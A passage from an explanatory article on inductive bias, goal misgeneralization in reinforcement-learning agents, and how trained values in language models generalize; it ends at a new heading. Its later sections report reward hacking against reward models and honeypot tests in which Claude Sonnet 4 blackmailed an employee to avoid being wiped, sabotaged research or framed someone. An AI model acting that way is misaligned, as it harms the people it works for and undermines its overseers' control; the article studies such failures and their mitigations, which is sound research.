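where pᵢ is the network that predicts label i and p_N is the final one. On a graph of the loss against the number of examples, L is the area between the learning curve and its final level. A simple feature, on this definition, is one that the network learns from few examples. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained only at a series of increasing dataset sizes. They also estimated costs for partly trained networks, since a learner may prefer a rough version of a feature to an exact one.

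They then trained ordinary networks on the full task with different amounts of data. To find out which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test pictures and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switch was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. As predicted, the networks switched to shape with less data when colour was noisier, and needed more data to switch from shape to watermarks when there were more watermark patterns.

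The theory considers only models that use one kind of feature at a time and predicts an abrupt switch between them, but the real networks switched gradually. The experiments used small networks with two hidden layers, because estimating L requires training a new network for every point on the curve. The theory remains untested on larger networks and on natural photographs, where features overlap.

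### When two models fit equally well

If two models are equally accurate on the training distribution, they have the same D, so the formula for the switch has no solution. Adding more of the same data doesn't change which model is selected, because the selection depends only on the description length L.

The cows on grass and camels on sand are an example of this. Suppose the grass rule takes 100 bits and the cow rule 1,000, and both predict every label. The grass rule's 900-bit advantage is the same after a billion photographs as after a thousand. A small difference in accuracy would eventually matter, but perhaps not within any realistic amount of data. If the cow rule saved a ten-thousandth of a bit per photograph, the learner would need nine million photographs before it switched.

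A distinguishing example, on which two hypotheses that agree on the training data make different predictions, provides far more evidence for choosing between them. If the grass rule gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the correct label for a cow in the desert, each such photograph adds about 10 bits to the rule's description length. About 90 of them would offset the 900-bit difference. Lee and colleagues' remark that a single picture would be enough applies to someone choosing between two finished classifiers, but a learner initially biased toward one of them may need many more.

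### What changes the preference

L also depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues measure it by how fast a particular network learns, and note that a learning algorithm can have any amount of prior knowledge built in. Anything that alters the learner can therefore change which of two equally accurate models has the lower L.

Architecture is one such influence. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers, the design behind most language models, with plain networks of fully connected layers. Each network had to decide whether a hidden subset of about half the bits in a string of d bits contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings make this rule harder to find. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but had trouble learning the rule for long strings, even when it was highly predictive. The plain networks coped worse with wrong labels but kept improving on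 complex rules as the data grew. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so these differences may not be due to architecture alone. With a fixed number of training steps, a larger dataset could slow the transformers' learning so much that they ended up less accurate. The calculation of switching points leaves out this effect because it assumes that the learner always finds the optimal model.

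The activation function, which each unit applies to its total input, has a large effect too. Most networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smoothed version of it. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), simplicity bias depends on common components such as ReLUs, and suitable replacements can weaken or remove it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the bias by searching for the activation function that gave the best results on a task. They described the function by its height at about 50 points and trained a new network for each step of the search.

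Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on pictures that combined ten digits with ten kinds of photograph, where both the digit and the photograph matched the label. The networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with an activation function chosen to favour photographs, trained on the same pictures, shifted partly towards the photograph, but with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the digit. To choose the function, the researchers had also used extra pictures in which only the photograph matched the label, so the design of the network supplied information missing from the training data.

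They also found tasks where the usual bias hurts performance. Plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can completely change the answer. New activation functions closed the gap. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single activation function learned from all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. On image classification, though, the search yielded little improvement over the ReLU, and when it started from a ReLU it ended close to the smoothed versions already in use. Teney and colleagues suggest that the standard design suits images because researchers developed it largely by trial and error on images.

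The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights, can affect which feature a network uses even when the network and the data are fixed. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that also revealed the label. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a faster optimiser used to train several recent language models. SGD tends to learn the strongest pattern first and the others later, while Muon changes the weights by equal amounts in all the relevant directions and learns the patterns together. When the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, the networks trained with SGD mostly followed the digit and those trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. Making the pixel brighter removed SGD's advantage, because the pixel then became the strongest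 pattern.

A second experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues gave a clearer case of two networks fitting the training data equally well. Each network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. One was trained with SGD and the other with a simplified version of Muon, and both learned those 14 pairings perfectly. The SGD network also handled the other 35, because it had learned one representation that all the formats could share. The network trained with simplified Muon had memorised each pairing separately and failed on the new ones.

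Initialisation matters less under good training practice. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the size of the initial weights in an image network. With SGD and a low learning rate, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged. It shrank to between 4 and 5 points with Muon or Adam, another common optimiser, and disappeared with a well-tuned version of SGD. The preference that Mingard and colleagues measured in untrained networks may therefore change during training. But the study varied only the overall size of the initial weights, so it does not show that training erases a preference for simple functions.

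Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can also reduce the number of bits needed to describe a complex feature, because the network has already learned much of the structure the feature requires. They did not test this. If pretraining reduced the description of the robust model in the invented example from 1,000 bits to 300, the first switch would come after about 1,100 examples instead of 5,000. Pretraining could reverse the outcome in the case of the cows and the grass. If a network had already learned to recognise animals, the cow rule might take fewer bits to describe than the grass rule, and the network would then learn the cow rule without seeing a cow in the desert.

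### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises an objection to explanations that appeal to simplicity. The paper discusses a theoretical method of prediction that gives more weight to sequences with shorter computer programs. Sterkenburg argues that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives likely things short names, so calling a function "simple" assumes a code, just as calling it "probable" assumes a distribution.

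The usual reply is the invariance theorem: for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. Sterkenburg points out that this fixed number can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that in some language the grass rule takes 100 bits and the cow rule 1,000. In a new language, a program that starts with 0 could mean the cow rule, and one that starts with 1 could mean whatever follows, read in the old language. The cow rule would then take 1 bit and the grass rule 101, which reverses their ranking without violating the theorem. Enough data will outweigh any fixed number of bits if two models differ in accuracy, but not if they fit equally well, so in that case the choice of language determines which model is simpler.

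Sterkenburg applies the objection to Mingard and colleagues. He accepts that a match between a network's preferences and a popular compression method is interesting and possibly significant, but he does not accept that the method stands in for a universal measure of simplicity, because any way of making predictions favours simplicity according to some code. To explain why networks succeed, one would still have to find out which data their bias suits.

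Mingard and colleagues can reply that other measures of complexity gave similar results. Paren lists several definitions that researchers have used, such as the number of straight pieces in a boundary or the ease of reading a feature from an untrained network, and expects them to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. But the agreement has limits. A single bright pixel seems simpler than a handwritten digit, yet SGD favoured the digit. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the activation functions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. A measure adapted from Teney and colleagues stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while their own measure, which compares a model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a stronger bias by this second measure did better after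 distribution shifts, while those with a weaker bias better resisted small changes designed to fool them.

Marty and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by using the network itself as the language, so that a feature counts as simple if a network learns it quickly. Under this definition, the claim that networks prefer simple features is still testable rather than circular. They measured how quickly a network learned each feature separately and correctly predicted which one it would use when several were available. They could make this prediction because they had built the data and knew every feature worth testing. For an ordinary collection of photographs or text, nobody has a complete list of the rules that fit, so nobody can work out in advance which of them a given network would learn most quickly.

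## When the undecided thing is a goal

When the drone was trained to fly to cows, its training flights left open whether its goal was the cows or the grass. Researchers have studied the same ambiguity in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule that turns its observations into actions) to collect more reward. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent after a distribution shift but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

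### Telling a wrong goal from an error

An agent that earns low reward after a shift may be pursuing the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization, or it may have stopped working. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can fail in either way. It moves through a simulated 3D world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes, gaining points for correct visits and losing points for wrong ones. In training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it steered around obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the bot into repeated penalties, whereas an agent moving at random would have ended with a score near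 zero.

The agent lacked the capability to cope with the upside-down view, whereas its failure with the misleading bot showed that it had learned the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since the agent gained points only for visiting the right sphere. This separates goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing by mistake. Shah, Varma and colleagues also require that the model could still do the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would get it to do so. Its actual behaviour must amount to doing some other task well. They do not require the network to represent a goal.

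Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more formal test. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a policy did. Either it was an agent pursuing some reward function R, or it was a "device" following some fixed policy d without any aim. Each R and each d has a prior weight η, so that

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d).

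A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and, on average, the agent explanation gives its trajectories the higher probability. In a small grid of squares, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. One that had memorized a single route and moved randomly elsewhere scored 0.07. The calculation needs a prior over all the goals an agent might have and quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so researchers use rougher checks there. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how well an agent does on a suspected substitute goal that was not used in its training.

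The distinction matters because fixing one failure can make the other worse. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. A better world model should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

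### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and is the only source of reward. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent has to learn skills that work on many of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere within reach. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

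"Reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, so inductive bias, rather than reward, determined which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect substitute goals to be easier to learn than intended ones, either because they use simpler features, which simplicity bias favors, or because the agent gets feedback on them more often.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly on some levels. Using just 2% of such levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. An agent that always ran past the coin would have lost at most 2% of the available reward, so a small difference in reward was enough for training to favour the coin. Over a long training run, 2% of levels can also provide many examples that distinguish the two goals. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, instead has the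 agent learn several hypotheses about the reward.

In a second game, agents needed more varied training than in the first before they stopped relying on location. Agents trained to steer a mouse to cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then put the training cheese at random within a region around the corner and made the region larger. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was now only a rough guide to where the cheese was.

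### Colour, shape and the choice of seed

In a third experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that the original test favoured the gem, because the agent saw a shrunken picture of the maze in which the line vanished about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. When they drew clearer objects and used smaller mazes, most of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed still preferred the gem.

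When the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the yellow gem, and most found their way as well as before. The split probably comes from how the network receives colour. Each picture arrives as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both, and earn the same training reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green grid later preferred the green line, while those relying on the red grid preferred the gem.

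They tested this idea on a plain black background, where an agent's choice between a red and a green line should reveal which grid it uses. That choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so the choice of grid explains much, but not all, of the apparent colour preference. A few agents were outliers. Of the 512 trained to reach a white line, for example, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

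The seed can therefore affect an agent's goal, just as it affected the shortcuts that D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers learned. The experiment also shows that candidate goals are hard to list in advance. A designer who thinks in terms of colours and shapes would probably not include "whatever is bright in the green grid".

### What an ambiguous environment permits

Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a general result about such cases in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let U be the training objective and V another objective with the same optimal policies in training, so that the environment is ambiguous between them. V diverges substantially from U if, under some other distribution, every optimal policy for V does very poorly on U. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it acts optimally under each of them.

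Their lemma assumes that the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, and that the training procedure may return any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Under these assumptions, the procedure may return an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for V under every distribution. U and V share their optimal policies on the training distributions, so this agent is also optimal for U there, and the procedure may return it. Under the distribution where the objectives diverge, the agent competently pursues V and does very badly by U.

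The proof is short because the second assumption already contains most of the conclusion. There, "may" means that, for all the developers know, training could return either agent. The lemma gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it leaves out inductive bias, which in practice could make one agent far more likely than the other. A developer who knew that a procedure never produced agents of the second kind could reject the assumption and with it the conclusion.

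The lemma also requires exact ambiguity, but agents can misgeneralize without it. If 2% of CoinRun levels have a displaced coin, going to the end is no longer optimal and the lemma does not apply, but an agent might still learn to do it. Langosco and colleagues found a case of this kind in a game that rewards an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had never earned reward in itself, but it had been a good enough strategy in training, where keys were scarce.

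### Preferences after one or two rounds of training

Predicting which goal an agent will end up with requires knowing more than what the environment permits. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict the goal from the agent's training history. Their agents saw small mazes from above and learned to reach an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and a fixed shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

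Brown and Young first trained one agent for each of the 12 possible goals, which combined three colours and four shapes. They then copied each agent eight times and gave each copy a second round of training on a different red or black object, which added 96 agents and brought the total to 108. For a second analysis, they trained 190 more agents, bringing the total to 298. The mazes for these agents could also contain a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

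Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had ever had as a goal. The 24 kinds of object made 276 pairs. For every pair, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

An agent whose abilities had broken down might choose erratically. To check for this, they gave each object A a score s(A) for each agent, and assumed that the agent picks A over B with probability

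1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

This rules out circular preferences and makes the choices constrain one another. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores differ by 1 at each step, so it should pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices were therefore mostly coherent, although their training did not require this.

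Shape influenced the choices more than colour on average, but the effect depended on the particular shape and colour. The cross had the strongest influence. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest influence. Colour had seemed to matter more than shape in the yellow line experiments, but those used different networks and objects, so neither result gives a general rule.

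Agents also kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still valued blue things and diamonds as well as crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature less strongly. An agent that had learned to reach a red diamond and was then trained on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they did not.

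### Simulating a training history

Their method for predicting these preferences, called latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers. It then simulates how training would change those numbers. It works as follows:

1. A list φ of ten entries describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The object's value to the agent is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table of numbers that is the same for all agents. S determines how quickly agents come to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.
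2. Values determine choices. The probability of reaching object a when b is also present is e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)), where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.
3. Every simulated agent starts with the same number in all ten places of w. Gradient ascent then changes w to increase P + τ·h(P), where P is the probability of reaching the training goal and h(P) is its entropy, which is largest when P is one half. The entropy term, weighted by τ, stops the goal's value from growing without limit.
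4. If there is a second round of training, the simulation continues from the w that the first round produced.

An outer loop adjusts S, τ and the starting number until the simulated choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. That makes 57 fitted numbers in total for the 298 agents.

When there is no distractor, the end point of each round has a simple formula. Training stops changing w when the value of the goal reaches 1/τ, which gives

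w_new = w_old + [ (1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] · Sᵀφ,

where φ describes the goal and v is its value before the round. The fitted numbers that Brown and Young report can be put into this formula to predict how an agent would choose between an object with the shape of its training goal and one with the colour.

| Training goal | Choice in the test | Reaches matching shape | Reaches matching colour | Reaches neither |
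|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross or red diamond | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond or red cross | 29% | 35% | 36% |

The formula also explains why old preferences persist and interfere with learning new ones. A round of training changes w only in the direction Sᵀφ, leaving its components perpendicular to that direction unchanged. The size of the change depends on the gap between the goal's current value and 1/τ, which is about 1.43. In the simulation, an untrained agent values a red cross at −1.38, so that value has to rise by 2.81. An agent already trained on the red diamond values the cross at −0.04, because it has come to value red. The value then has to rise by only 1.47, so w moves about half as far towards valuing crosses.

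Brown and Young tested the method on training histories it had not seen by fitting it to three quarters of the histories and predicting the rest. They also fitted it to agents with one round of training and predicted the preferences of agents with two rounds. The table compares the method with simpler versions, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted choices (lower is better).

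| | Unseen histories of all kinds | Two rounds, predicted from one |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the rounds | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last round | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Treating all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last round alone is clearly not enough to predict an agent's preferences. The order of the first and last rounds matters much less, at least on average. When fitted to all the data, the method predicted the favourite in 87.7% of pairs with a clear favourite, or 79.0% after discarding the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Scores fitted separately to each agent's observed choices reached a divergence of 0.092, so the method still misses some structure.

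These are good predictions, but the setting was built to make them possible. The objects differ only in colour and shape, and the method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and at most two rounds of training, and they trained only one agent, with one seed, for each history. The seed mattered a lot for the agents that learned to find a yellow line, so some apparent effects of training history could be chance. This is less likely for the main findings, because similar patterns appeared across many combinations of colour and shape. Anyone applying the method to a richer environment would first have to know which features the agent might value.

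### One goal or several drives?

Descriptions of goal misgeneralization usually name a single substitute goal, such as moving right or going to the corner. Some of the CoinRun evidence fits this well. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall beside the coin or just moving right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

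Other evidence from the same game is harder to explain with a single goal. The learning algorithm trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, but the actor moved past the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible coin.

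Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which only some goals could be specified to the agent explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and their choice among them was "often inexplicable". The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment may act like an instruction that determines which goal the agent pursues. This is compatible with Brown and Young's finding of coherent preferences, because their scores predict how often an agent chooses an object over 100 episodes in different mazes. If the split is 60 to 40, the scores do not explain the agent's choice in any single episode.

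Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for such deciding features in one of the cheese-seeking networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in some it went to neither the cheese nor the corner. Three distances, measured from the cheese to the corner and to the point where the paths separated, were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps needed to get there, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to have attracted the network.

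They also found part of the mechanism behind cheese-seeking. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 grids of activations had high values at the location of the cheese. Replacing those 11 with grids from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at the deciding point in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the grids came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. This did not always work, and moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must also have contributed.

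This network can still be described as having a single goal, such as "cheese if it is close, otherwise the corner", because one can invent a reward function that any given behaviour maximises. Shah, Varma and colleagues accept that several goals may fit a model's behaviour in a given setting, and that there is no unique objective behind it. A better way to choose between descriptions is to compare how well each predicts new behaviour and how much it assumes. For the mouse, a description with two goals and three distances predicts more than "it seeks the cheese" does, but it still fails in more than one maze in six. For the agents that chose between coloured shapes, a list of values for separate features works well. An agent that is drawn to blue things, diamonds and crosses has something more like a set of drives than one goal that it extends wrongly.

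There are also cases in between. In another game that Shah, Varma and colleagues designed, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. By the end of these longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters. It then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples, but less single-mindedly than an agent that cared only about shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

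Whether an agent is described as having one wrong goal or several drives affects how one would test it. A single wrong goal should show up in any one situation where it and the intended goal require different actions, but an agent with several drives whose strength depends on the circumstances can pass one such test and fail the next. Someone who tested the cheese-seeking network only in mazes with the cheese close by could easily have concluded that it had learned the intended goal.

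## How the values trained into language models extend to new situations

The agents that ran past coins or chose between coloured shapes started with random weights, so their goals came from the reward and from the biases of a small network. A company that trains a language model to be honest and helpful starts with a network that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about honesty, blackmail and rebellious robots. The company's training can cover only a small share of the situations the model will meet, and the model's behaviour in the rest depends heavily on what it learned from that writing.

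### Why pretraining acts as an inductive bias

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document, but it has no settled character and will write a villain's speech as readily as a nurse's. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example conversations in which an assistant responds the way they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

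Each training stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so pretraining biases every later stage. If the fine-tuning data consist only of chats, the rules "never blackmail anyone" and "never blackmail anyone in a chat" fit them equally well. By Mingard and colleagues' calculation, such data leave the odds between the two rules where pretraining set them. Real fine-tuning may shift the odds somewhat, but the chats alone still can't decide between the rules.

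### Reward models

Most requests to a chat model have no single correct answer, so developers need another way to score responses. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two responses people will prefer. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training adjusts the scores so that

1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

matches the probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁. The preferences leave one thing open by construction, since adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. That is easy to correct. It is harder to deal with responses unlike any that people have compared.

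Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how reward models score such responses. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion weights. Copies of the same size differed only in the seed, which fixed their initial weights and sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. On one task, judging summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

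Each reward model then picked the best of several new summaries. The table shows how often two of the largest models made the same choice.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Agreement would fall with longer lists anyway, because they contain more summaries of nearly equal quality. But at every list length, agreement was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

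When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries instead of taking one at random, the average score rose by 2.21 according to that model, 1.96 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 according to models from other runs. A developer who checked a reward model only against others from the same run would therefore have missed about half of the exaggeration they would have found by checking it against models from other runs. The gap did not disappear in larger models.

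Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on these errors than picking from a list does, because it changes the model that writes the responses. That model can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually maximise

average reward − λ · D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model in training and the original one, and λ sets the penalty for moving away. Eisenstein and colleagues used a much larger reward model as the judge. When they trained a chat model against single reward models of the smallest size, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced the judge's average score from 1.43 to −0.35. With the same low penalty, training against the mean of five reward models gave a score of 0.04 if the five shared a pretraining run and 1.22 if they did not.

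Averaging reward models removes only the errors they don't share. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning with the mean of five reward models, about half of the chat model's responses contained them. Summaries also doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this failure mathematically by showing that if reward models share a bias, a larger ensemble brings the trained model closer to the best policy for the biased average.

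### Training on the test, and training on something else

Reward models are only one source of a chat model's values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how training examples affect the way Anthropic's Claude models behave. Their main tests were honeypots, fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that the employee who is about to wipe the model is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The others give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

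Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally encouraged the misbehaviour, training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the honeypots the model acted by itself. It seems to have treated them as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in such stories. In the sabotage test, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour was partly tied to the name.

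They then gave Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

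To get responses with more reasoning, the researchers told the model to consider things like honesty, social norms and its own uncertainty, then deleted these instructions from the transcripts before training on them. In the advice data, by contrast, a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model only gives advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour in the honeypots was 19%, so training on conversations about dilemmas was not enough by itself.

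Automated audits, which cover a wider range of misconduct than the honeypots, showed differences between the best of these models that the honeypots alone could not. Training on honeypots had not reduced misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice scored best on the audits' overall measure.

This is underspecification, because a model can score about 1% in the honeypots either because it won't harm people to get its way or because it has learned to decline this particular sort of temptation. Both models belong to the same near-optimal set when judged by the honeypots. The comparison shows that this set contains models that behave differently elsewhere. It doesn't show how often any one training procedure would produce each kind, because the models had different training data rather than just different seeds.

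The same score is also stronger evidence of good behaviour in new situations for a model trained on giving advice than for one trained on similar honeypots. The test is a distribution shift for the advice-trained model, whereas it is close to ordinary held-out data for the other, and doing well after one shift is some reason to expect good behaviour after another. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model should learn why an action is right as well as which action to take. Their results fit this conclusion, but the rewritten answers may also have differed from the originals in other ways, and the researchers don't have a full explanation of why their methods work.

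### Changing what comes before the chats

If the misbehaviour came from pretraining, changing what a model learns before its chat training should reduce it even when the chat training stays the same. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents that language models had written in the style of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned it on a general set of chats and compared it with a model given the same fine-tuning but not the documents. Fourteen million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution were enough to reduce misbehaviour significantly. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

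Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Some described how a character set boundaries or handled criticism of itself. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect. The comparison model skipped the extra stage, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would have come from the same amount of neutral text.

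When the researchers turned the documents about the constitution into questions and answers, models remembered the content less well. They suggest this is because a base model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas chats may teach it that the assistant tends to make up answers on the subject.

Models trained on the documents stayed ahead of a baseline model through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was designed to make models less harmful, so it was unlikely to undo the documents' benefits. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks would be a harder test. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes other ways of correcting such behaviour, notes that the study did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

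In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes that Kutasov and colleagues report, because the most direct method they tried, showing the model thousands of examples of the right behaviour, was among the least effective. They found better methods by trying many datasets. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training drew on these lessons, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself.

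### Behaving well, and behaving well when tested

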